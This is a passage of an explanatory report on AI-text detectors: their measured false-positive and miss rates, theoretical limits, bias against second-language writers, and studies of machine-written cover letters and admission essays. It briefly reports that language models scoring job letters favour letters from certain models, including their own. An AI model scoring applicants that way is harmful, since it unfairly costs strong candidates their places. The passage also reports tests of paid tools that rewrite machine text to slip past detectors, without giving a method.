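The NeurIPS chairs rejected 77 papers on a detector's score alone, while Schneier and Sanders doubt that any program can keep telling human prose from machine prose. Whether detectors are good enough to justify punishing people depends on how often they are wrong, and the companies that sell them are not the best source for that. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* puts the company's false positive rate at 1 in 10,000. Brian Jabarian, who also worked on the Philippine interview experiment, says in the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that detector companies' websites claim 99% success and that buyers can't check this without running a benchmark.

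### Tests by outsiders

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open-source one. They used 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and customer reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. In every genre, the commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 2.4% of the human passages and missed at most 7% of the machine-written ones. The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre, which is too many for its results to justify accusing anyone.

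These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each threshold to best separate the human-written from the machine-written passages they were scoring. An institution can't do that, since it doesn't know which of its submissions are machine-written. With a threshold of 0.5 for every detector, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4, while Pangram missed 2% and GPTZero 3%.

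Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026, at their default settings. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each, all from before 2022, by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of these as machine-written. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages. When three recent models wrote from a short, plain request, each detector caught at least 99% of the passages. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

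A test on scientific abstracts found a much wider range of miss rates. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. They sent the detector Pangram 400 rewrites by each model, along with 5,000 untouched abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those by the newest model tested, which Meta made.

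The largest recent test, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), used 24 public collections of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Pangram's newest version flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers were confident people had written. The test is not fully independent, because one of the researchers works at Pangram.

| Test of Pangram | Version | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine-written texts missed |
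|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 2025 | 0% to 0.75%, depending on genre | 0% to 2% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0% from plain requests, 10% when imitating an author |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |
| Desai and colleagues | 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

Across the tests, Pangram very rarely flagged human writing produced without any AI help. The share of machine writing it missed varied from test to test, even when the version was the same. A flag on a long, unedited text is therefore strong evidence of machine writing, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence of human writing.

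Nearly all the human texts are old, because researchers need to be sure that no model wrote them. Today's writers may have picked up habits from the chatbots they read every day, and old texts can't show whether detectors would mistake these writers' work for a machine's.

Desai and colleagues also found that general-purpose models now match the specialised detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts and, like Pangram, caught 97% of the fully machine-written ones. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine Granta for investigating a prize-winning story by asking Claude whether AI had written it. Desai and colleagues think this approach would have been reasonable a few months later.

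Unlike Pangram, these models can give reasons, which an accused author could try to answer. But the reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date too early for language models. Among texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas, it classified only 35% correctly when it used this argument, compared with 80% when it didn't.

### What an error rate means for authors

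An editor can't work out from a false positive rate alone what share of the flagged authors are innocent, because that share also depends on how many submissions are machine-written.

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, 2,000 of them machine-written, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 1,800 of the machine-written submissions and 80 of the 8,000 human-written ones, so about 4% of the submissions it flags are human-written. If only 100 submissions are machine-written, it flags 90 of them and 99 human-written ones, so an editor who rejected every flagged submission would be wrong more than half the time.

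| False positive rate | Innocent authors flagged if 2,000 of 10,000 are machine-written | Innocent authors flagged if 100 of 10,000 are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 10 |
| 1% | 80 | 99 |
| 5% | 400 | 495 |
| Guilty authors flagged | 1,800 | 90 |

Detection is hardest to defend where cheating is rare, because an editor has little reason to suspect any particular author before seeing the score. Machine-written text was common at *Clarkesworld* and on the NeurIPS track, so detection was easier to defend there.

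Pangram made one error in 5,000 abstracts, a rate that would produce fewer than two false accusations among 8,000 authors. Nakajima and Mizuno calculate that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%, which would produce nine. An appeals process could handle either number. But both figures apply only if all 8,000 people wrote without help from a model, and many people now use one.

Checking several texts per person raises the chance of wrongly flagging someone, so institutions that do this need a lower false positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays, an honest applicant who submits five has almost a 5% chance of at least one flag, provided the errors are independent.

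### Short, edited and translated texts

Detectors do worse on short texts, as the NeurIPS chairs found with their shorter windows. Jabarian and Imas looked separately at passages of under 50 words. Pangram's false positive rate rose to 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero missed 20% of the restaurant reviews written by one model. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages. The samples were small, but these results are a reason not to punish anyone over a survey answer or a two-line comment.

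Accuracy is harder to measure on AI-edited text, because people disagree about what counts as an error. Some of the collections that Desai and colleagues used label any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, including a set of lightly edited texts in which typically 2% of the words had changed. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that an institution should test a detector against its own rule, because a detector that does well on general benchmarks may fail at a conference or a university.

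Even good detectors can flag text that AI has only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 43% of human texts and GPTZero 65% after a small, older model made extremely minor changes to them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero between 38% and 49%. The NeurIPS chairs found no such problem in their ten passages, though the study of abstracts used a looser standard, counting any score above 0.5 as a flag.

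How often a detector flags human drafts polished by a model matters far more than its tiny error rate on untouched writing. Suppose a journal allows such polishing, 2,000 of its 8,000 human authors use it, and the detector flags half of them. That would be 1,000 people wrongly accused, whereas a false positive rate of 0.1% across all 8,000 would produce eight. A journal that bans all AI editing could count the same 1,000 flags as correct.

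If a scientist writes a paper in Korean and a model translates it, the argument is the scientist's but a machine chose every English word. Desai and colleagues left all non-English texts out of their count of false positives because they suspected that some involved machine translation. That made the count cleaner, but authors who rely on translation can't use the figure to judge their own risk of being flagged.

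### Text that somebody has rewritten to pass

Some companies sell tools that rewrite machine-written text to get it past detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran their machine-written passages through one of these tools in 2025, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, but GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* later found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of abstracts after such rewriting. Together, the tests show that a detector that works against one rewriting tool may not work against another. They don't show that Pangram got worse, because they used different texts and tools.

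If the second result is typical, an honest author who used a model to polish a draft is more likely to be flagged than a cheat who pays to have machine-written text disguised. Penalties based on detection would then mostly punish people who didn't know they had a reason to hide their use of a model.

Senders can also evade detection without trying, because models change. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors, set each to flag 1% of human abstracts, and tested them on later models from the same company. The detectors caught at least 85% of rewritten abstracts from 18 of the 20 new models, but only 27% from GPT-5 and 4% from Meta's newest model. Detection failed suddenly with particular releases rather than declining gradually as the detectors aged.

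Covering every model at once has drawbacks. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side and flagged an abstract if any detector did, they caught nearly all the machine-written abstracts but also flagged 12% of the human ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the rewrites by Meta's newest model. The worst failures occurred where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. An institution could therefore collect some text from each new model and compare its vocabulary with that of earlier models before relying on an old detector.

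### Must detection fail in the end?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues argue that detection must weaken as machine text becomes more like human text. They measure the gap between the two with the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine's text falls in the set and the probability that a person's does. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text with equal probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

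Any detector divides all possible texts into those it flags and those it doesn't. Its recall and its false positive rate are the probabilities that a machine's text and a person's text fall in the flagged set. The difference between them can't exceed TV, so:

recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between machine-written and human-written texts is 0.2 and an institution accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of machine-written texts. Sadasivan and colleagues derive a similar limit on the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one. That chance is at most 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is 68% when TV is 0.2, compared with 50% for guessing.

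Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but point out that total variation distance (TV) grows with the amount of text the detector sees. Two sources that are nearly indistinguishable in one sentence can be easy to tell apart over hundreds of sentences.

For example, suppose a stylistic feature appears in 50% of human sentences and 60% of machine sentences, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is then 0.1. A detector counts the sentences with the feature and flags a text if the count is so high that only about 1% of human texts would reach it. This detector catches about 7% of machine-written texts that are 25 sentences long, nearly 40% of those with 100 sentences, and about 95% of those with 400, roughly the length of a research paper.

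The amount of text a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the gap between human and machine writing in a single sentence. If a better model halves the gap, the detector needs about four times as much text. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this on real text. Giving a simple detector two passages from the same source instead of one raised its chance of ranking a machine's text above a person's from 73% to 97%.

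Both results are correct, and the dispute is about which assumptions fit real submissions. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models will write more like people. Their evidence came from artificial data and from GPT-2, released in 2019, and later models haven't clearly followed the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relationship between a model's release date and how often Pangram missed its text. That makes sense if companies train chatbots to give good answers rather than to write like a typical person. But a sender can ask a chatbot to imitate a person, and Epoch AI's results suggest that this narrows the gap between machine and human writing.

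Chakraborty and colleagues assume that more text is available and that each new sentence adds information. If sentences depend heavily on one another, the detector needs more of them. A university that asks for 500 words can't ask for 8,000 just to make a detector work, and if the applicant wrote half the sentences, the text doesn't have a single source. The assumption fits much better for a journal that can look at an author's last ten papers.

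Both theories also concern the best possible detector, which would calculate exactly how likely each text is to come from a person or a machine. Real detectors have to learn this from examples. The detectors that caught only 4% of rewrites by Meta's newest model had not been trained on its writing, and a detector that had been trained on it caught 97%. So the model's text was easy to distinguish from human text, and the older detectors failed because they lacked examples of it. For now, unfamiliar models and deliberate disguise seem to be bigger problems than the theoretical limit.

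### Second-language writers

The best-known objection to detectors comes from a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and four colleagues. They ran seven detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language (Liang 2025, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*). The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays but wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

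Those 18 essays had especially predictable wording, which many early detectors used as a sign of machine writing. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. The sample was small, but an average error rate of 61% was far too high to be due to chance.

The best newer detectors don't appear to share the bias against second-language writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and they found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had submitted English test scores. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also reports that carefully developed detectors need not have this bias.

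In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to a professional editing company before ChatGPT was released. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Some rates changed after a human editor improved the English, with one detector's rising from 20% to 27% and another's falling from 17% to 8%. A university that chooses a detector because it is free could easily repeat what happened in 2023.

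*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites the detection company Turnitin's own finding that its detector's results differed significantly between native and second-language writers only in texts of under 300 words. Many application essays are about that length. The paper also notes that the evidence of detectors misjudging autistic writers is still anecdotal.

An institution could try to protect unusual writers by requiring two detectors to agree. If their errors are independent, two detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of texts will both wrongly flag only 0.01%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) seems at first to support this approach. Two detectors both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, close to the 5,422 expected by chance.

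Detectors may make the same errors within one group of writers even if their errors look independent across the whole web. In the 2023 experiment, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about three at most. A second detector that reacts to the same features of style therefore offers little protection to the people who most need it.

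### People as detectors

Human readers vary even more than software. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people to judge whether non-fiction articles were machine-written and to explain why. Those who rarely or never used language models did poorly and were overconfident. Five who often used them for writing and editing did well, especially when they voted as a group. The test included paraphrased text and text that a model had altered to sound more human (eSchool News, 2025).

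Most institutions don't have five such people to read every submission. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, about half of them machine-written according to GPTZero. Shown one essay of each kind, the officers would have found the machine-written one more suspicious about 70% of the time. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they thought were probably machine-written, which implies they suspected roughly a third of all the human essays. At that rate, the journal would falsely accuse more than 2,500 of its 8,000 human authors.

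An institution won't eliminate false accusations by giving up detection software. Its readers will still form suspicions, usually without recording them, and an applicant can't appeal against an unrecorded suspicion. Expert readers are better suited to checking the few texts that a good detector has flagged, as long as they don't simply defer to its score.

### A test that could settle it

The strongest case for punishing people based on a detector's result relies on tests of old, unedited human writing, while the strongest case against it relies on tests of edited and disguised text. A single trial could cover both if an outside body ran it on submissions like those the institution receives.

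To test a detector, volunteers would write new texts under supervision. Some would write in a second language, and some would then use a model for whatever editing or translation the institution allows. To show with 95% confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 texts, the testers would need about 3,000 texts from each group with no false flags. The machine-written texts would come from models released since the detector's last update. The testers would also pay some participants for every machine-written text that got through, since real cheats have a similar incentive. They would set the thresholds beforehand, publish the results for each group separately, and repeat the trial whenever an important new model appeared.

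If the detector passed for every group of human writers, the NeurIPS chairs would have good grounds for rejecting papers on its score. If it failed only on permitted editing, institutions could still use it, as Clarke uses his check, to decide what a person should read more closely. If paid participants easily got past it, it would catch only careless senders, and institutions would have to decide whether that justified checking everyone.

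## Whether cover letters and essays still say anything about the applicant

Employers have reason to worry about machine-written cover letters only if letters used to help them choose applicants, and to keep asking for letters only if they still help. The best evidence on both points comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short proposal that serves as a cover letter.

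### What a tailored letter was worth

Galdin and Silbert obtained the site's records for about 61,000 coding jobs, most worth $30 to $250, which employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a Meta language model to mark the proposals on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood how complex the task was. Four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring marks counted double, but a proposal got no tailoring marks if it was almost identical to another by the same freelancer. The total ran from 0 to 18. On a sample of proposals, the model's marks differed from human readers' marks no more than the readers' marks differed from one another.

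Effort was measured as the time between a freelancer opening the job post and sending the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half, far less than most people would spend on a letter for a permanent job.

Even so, before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers were paying for the tailoring, and Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they paid extra for the general qualities. Employers couldn't see how long freelancers spent on an application, but tailoring was informative because those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

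By spring 2024 the premium for a score one standard deviation higher had fallen to about $15. The drop per point was steeper, from about $9 to about $3, because scores had also become more spread out and a standard deviation now covered more points. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, proposals that took more time tended to score lower. A tailored proposal also no longer predicted a five-star rating.

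The time applicants spent on their cover letters still predicted how good their work would be, almost as strongly as it had before chatbots. But employers could no longer tell from the letters which applicants had been careful. Freelancer.com could show employers how long each applicant had spent, but applicants would soon learn to leave the page open for ten minutes before pasting in a chatbot's letter.

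Employers relied more on reputation, which the site calculates mostly from a freelancer's past work and reviews.

| One standard deviation more of | Worth before ChatGPT | Worth in March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

### A simulated market without letters

Galdin and Silbert modeled the pre-ChatGPT market to estimate how losing the signal would affect hiring. In the model, each freelancer knows their own ability and what the job would cost them to do, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More effort usually produces a more tailored proposal, and able people find the effort easier, as in Spence's account. Employers estimate each freelancer's ability from their price, proposal and record, then hire whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

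The researchers then inferred how burdensome each freelancer found the effort of writing a proposal from how much effort the freelancer made and how much a better proposal raised the chance of being hired. They estimated that employers would pay $97 more for someone at the 80th percentile of ability than for someone at the 20th. The other information employers could see about a freelancer, including reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able freelancers also tended to find the effort more burdensome, perhaps because they had better-paid work elsewhere.

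Removing proposals from a simulated market, so that freelancers competed on price and record alone, led employers to hire people in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and people in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers with high costs lost the most, 24%, because they could no longer show why they were worth the extra money.

The 19% fall in jobs won by able freelancers comes from a simulation, although *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites it as direct evidence of what AI has done to hiring. The simulated market is one in which proposals are worthless and nothing else has changed since 2022. Real employers were still paying something for tailoring in 2024, and they can message applicants before choosing, which employers in the model can't. Ability in the model is inferred from bids and effort, so the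 measure is only as good as the assumption that able people find tailoring easier. The simulation is probably close to a worst case for what this market could lose from letters alone.

Even then, the total losses are modest. The share of jobs filled falls by 1.5%, wages fall by 5%, and the combined gains of employers and workers fall by 1%. Employers as a group lose almost nothing, because the less able people they hire earn lower wages.

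### What happened when the AI tool arrived

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studies what employers on the same site actually did. On 19 April 2023, without warning, Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored letter from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers couldn't see who had the button or who had pressed it. The study covers 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 web programming and internet marketing jobs, from three months before the launch to five months after.

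They scored each letter's tailoring from 0 to 1 by how many of the job post's important words it shared. A word counts for more if it appears often in a text and rarely in others. This is cruder than having a language model read the letter, since an applicant can repeat the words of a job post without understanding it, but it needs little enough computing to use on millions of bids.

Cui and colleagues compared 3,853 freelancers who had the button with 14,395 who didn't, before and after the launch. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and people who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access. Users sent over three-quarters of the letters within a minute of clicking. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by about 5%, but that result isn't reliable. It disappears if the two groups'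 callback rates were already diverging slightly for other reasons, which is plausible because those with the button were much more active on the site and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch.

The change in employers' behaviour is much clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The weight of reputation in callbacks rose by 22%. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who hadn't.

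Employers also discounted letters written without the button. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for these letters, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some applicants who didn't use the button may have used ChatGPT, but others had presumably written their own letters and benefited less from the work because employers couldn't tell those letters from machine-written ones.

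Even before the launch, tailoring decided few callbacks. Roughly 7% of bids got a callback then, and a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored was about half a percentage point more likely to get one. After the launch, the same difference in tailoring was associated with an increase of about a quarter of a point.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or a completed project, and no change in what freelancers bid or what winners were paid.

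### How both papers can be right

The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because they measure different things. The simulation seems to predict serious damage, but its large numbers are about who gets the jobs. Cui and colleagues looked at how many jobs employers filled and at what price, and found that the market carried on as before. A 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to see in their charts. Nor would their totals show whether employers had filled the same number of jobs with less able people.

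If employers were hiring worse people, more projects should have failed, and pay should have fallen by roughly the simulation's 5%. Cui and colleagues found neither. But small coding jobs are fairly easy to complete, and five months may be too short for pay to adjust.

The remaining disagreement is about how well a work history replaces a letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a freelancer's visible record explains only about 3% of differences in ability. If they are right, employers who switched to relying on that record are more confident in their choices than they should be, but if the estimate is too low, they have lost little by switching. Neither paper measures how able the people hired after 2023 were, so their data can't resolve the disagreement.

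In either case, the switch is bad for newcomers. A freelancer with no reviews used to be able to win a job with a low price or a good letter, but the letter now counts for much less. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of applicants after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site, up from 71% before.

In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests live conversations and tests for the more valuable jobs, and trial contracts in which an employer pays someone to do the first 10% of the work. Trials suit newcomers, who don't need a track record to take one. With a typical winning bid of about $113, an employer who tried three freelancers would spend around $23 on the two it turned down, much less than the $97 difference between a good freelancer and a weak one in the model. But it is hard to find a tenth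 of a job that can be done separately, and three people willing to do it.

### Dutch students and the recruiters who read their letters

Letters might matter more for a first permanent job, where applicants have little work history and employers want to know about motivation. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested this in spring 2024 with 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities. Each student had about an hour to write a letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. A randomly chosen group could use the free GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and the rest could not use any language model. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

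ChatGPT improved the letters by about 0.2 standard deviations overall. The weakest letters gained the most, about 0.3, so the gap between good and bad letters narrowed. Most of the improvement was in the opening and closing paragraphs. The recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, but neither improved measurably. Students asked for help with the motivation section in about 70% of the conversations, but a model can't supply a student's reasons for wanting a job without information about the student. Clarity stayed the same because ChatGPT removed over a third of the language errors but also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

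The recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence, partly because there were so few students. The recruiters gave about 28% of the other students a high chance of an interview, and the true figure with ChatGPT could be from roughly 14% to 48%. Current models are also far better than GPT-3.5, and an applicant can give one a CV, old essays and a few spoken notes about why they want the job.

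In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues paid 401 recruiters to grade five letters each from a set of twelve, six of which came from students who had used ChatGPT. The researchers told some recruiters nothing about this, told others that a few of the letters had involved ChatGPT, and told others which ones. Recruiters who had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

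Recruiters who knew which letters involved ChatGPT didn't mark them down. But they rated the best letters written without it more highly than recruiters who had to guess, and were more likely to want to interview their writers. Abbas Nejad and colleagues conclude that recruiters reward people who write well unaided. However, recruiters who knew only that some letters had involved ChatGPT gave these strong unaided letters lower marks than recruiters who knew nothing, so knowing which letters they were may mostly have removed a suspicion that the warning created. There were only two such letters, too few to separate the effect of the label from the letters' own peculiarities.

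About half of the recruiters wanted applicants to disclose their use of AI. But if employers reward unaided writing and can't recognise it, applicants who used AI have a strong reason to say they didn't. Asking for disclosure would then favour those who lied, unless applicants could also show how they wrote the letter.

The researchers also estimated the wider loss of output, using a model in which the best graduates should end up at the best firms and inflated letters make this less likely. The loss was at most 0.8%, close to the 1% in the Freelancer.com simulation, though both figures depend heavily on their models' assumptions.

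### Telling experts from novices

Hiring studies usually can't check whether an employer judged an applicant correctly. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) avoided this problem by choosing writers whose backgrounds they knew. In 2023 they recruited 343 people online who had worked in one field but not in another, such as data science but not management consulting. Each wrote a pitch for a job or a start-up in each field, and could then rewrite each pitch with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read eight pitches each, knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated the probability that the writer had worked in the field.

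ChatGPT made the pitches better on average and more alike. Evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, when the truth was about 50%. But ChatGPT made it harder for them to tell which writers were experts, and they were willing to pay about $2 more, on top of $37, for an outside check such as a background investigation.

Cowgill and colleagues put the increase in screening errors at 4% to 9%. The 4% figure measures how unsure the evaluators were, and the 9% figure measures how wrong they were on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to changes in small errors. The plain average of the squared errors rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance.

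Even when nobody had used ChatGPT, the evaluators had a higher average squared error than the 0.25 they would have had by ignoring every pitch and always answering 50%. They gave a probability above 60% to 36% of the pitches by experts and to 32% of those by novices. So the pitches contained only a little information, and the evaluators read far too much into it. Real applicants write about themselves at greater length and with more at stake, so their letters may be more revealing. But employers may also have overrated what they learned from letters long before chatbots.

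Whether writing help makes experts easier or harder to spot depends on who gains more from it, which explains why studies disagree. Suppose readers would give an expert's pitch 6 points and a novice's 4. If a model adds 1 point to the expert's and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and readers can't tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they score 9 and 5, and the expert is easier to spot. Cowgill and colleagues found that novices gained slightly more overall. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, experts gained more, and evaluators judged those writers more accurately when the writers had ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that people who know a field's English vocabulary can steer the model and spot its mistakes, even if their general English is weak.

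This fits the résumé experiment, in which software that only corrected errors helped people find work without making employers less satisfied. It also suggests that banning AI in applications could make employers worse at choosing among foreign candidates. But the expert's advantage in steering models may shrink as models get better at writing without guidance.

### When a model reads the letter

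When an employer has a language model score applications, a letter's score may depend on which model wrote it. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the letters out of ten. For the same candidate and job, letters by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored almost a point higher on average than letters by a small, free model that runs on a laptop. Some of the models also favoured their own writing. In the earlier Tilburg experiment, ChatGPT also gave higher grades to letters it had helped to write.

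When the scoring model was also given the CV, the favourite writer's advantage over the average fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. By comparison, the gap between well-matched and moderately matched candidates, judged on CVs alone, was 2.25 points. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of who had written the letters. An employer that screens with a model can avoid most of this effect by scoring letters only alongside CVs, and could avoid the rest by not scoring letters at all. If a model writes every applicant's letter from their CV and the job post, the letter gives the employer little information that the CV doesn't.

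### How many applications employers receive

The average job in Galdin and Silbert's data attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after. Employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, but that was a much smaller share of the total, so a freelancer's letter was more likely to go unread. Each application was less than half as likely to win the job as before.

Most of the growth came from new applicants. The number of freelancers applying rose by 46%, even though the later period was slightly shorter, while the average number of applications per freelancer rose by 23%. Freelancer.com already limits bids. In 2023, free members could make six a month, and members on the cheapest plan that included the AI button could make 100. Cui and colleagues think these limits may explain why the button didn't cause a sudden surge in applications.

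Ordinary job sites have no such limits. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen by 45% in a year, according to a New York Times article that Cui and colleagues cite. Language models are a likely cause, but a weak job market and one-click application forms also increase applications, and the 45% figure doesn't separate their effects.

The extra applications can also make letters less informative, because applicants who expect nobody to read their letters have little reason to write good ones. This could end the use of cover letters even in fields where a careful reader can still learn something from them.

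### Admission essays

Universities have more to lose than employers on Freelancer.com if writing stops being informative about applicants. Their applicants are mostly 17 or 18, with no customer reviews and little work history, and Cui and colleagues name college admissions as a setting where the alternatives to writing may be weak or absent. Universities also can't give applicants a short trial, as an employer can by hiring a freelancer for the first part of a job. They do have school grades and, in some countries, test scores, but they often ask for essays because too many applicants have good grades and scores.

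Before ChatGPT, essays were an important signal of students' quality in college admissions, according to 2022 work by Gandil and Leuven that Galdin and Silbert cite. It is much less clear whether they still are. In the master's applications that Isley and colleagues studied, AI-written essays were widespread and applicants who sent them did worse. Admissions staff may have recognised the style and disliked it, the essays may have been duller, or weaker applicants may have been more likely to use AI. Only in the last case could the university learn something about applicants from their use of AI, and only until strong applicants used it as well.

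Personal essays may hold up better than cover letters as evidence about applicants. In the Tilburg experiment, ChatGPT helped with standard paragraphs but not with the applicant's own reasons, and a personal essay is nearly all reasons and experience. But the students in that experiment had an hour and an old model. An applicant with a month and a current model can tell it about their childhood until it has enough material. The resulting essay might be accurate and moving, but written entirely by the model. A university could still use it to learn what the applicant had done, but would need a supervised sample to judge how well the applicant thinks or writes.

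The claims in an essay are also hard to check. An employer can confirm a job title with a phone call, but a university can't easily find out whether an applicant spent a summer caring for a grandparent. Language models make it easier to invent such a story convincingly.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Freelancer.com, or any site like it, could test whether letters still help employers choose by hiding them for a random half of jobs. Employers would still see each applicant's price and record. If the people hired in both groups did equally good work, the letters would no longer be helping. If 80% of hires normally earn a good rating and letters raise that by two percentage points, about 6,400 completed jobs in each group would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The site fills that many within months. Outside programmers could grade a sample of the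 finished code to avoid relying on employers' ratings, which may depend on what the letter led them to expect.

The site should report results for newcomers separately. Letters might no longer help employers judge freelancers with 50 reviews but still help them judge those with none. In that case, an employer could ask only newcomers to write one.

Large employers could run a similar trial on graduate recruitment, although they would have to wait a year or more to see how people performed. Universities could start sooner because they already hold the records. Readers who don't know the year or the outcome could score essays from before and after 2022. The university could then check how well the scores predict first-year marks after controlling for school grades. Studying only admitted students would make essays look less informative than they are, but this bias would matter less when comparing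 years if the university had given essays the same weight throughout. Marks from supervised exams would be best, since a student who had a model write the essay may have had it write the coursework too.

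## Whether machine-written papers, grant bids and peer reviews are worse

Employers rarely learn how good their rejected applicants were. Scientific journals keep better records, because editors and reviewers judge a paper's content and write down their verdicts. Those records can help show whether the extra submissions since ChatGPT are junk or sound work by people who used to struggle to write it up.

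Submissions can get worse on average even as the number of sound papers rises. Suppose a journal used to receive 100 papers, of which 40 were sound, and now receives 142, of which 50 are. The sound share has fallen from 40% to 35%, so the editors are right that the average has got worse. The journal also receives ten more sound papers, but its editors have 42 more papers to read and may not find them all.

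### Seven thousand submissions to one journal

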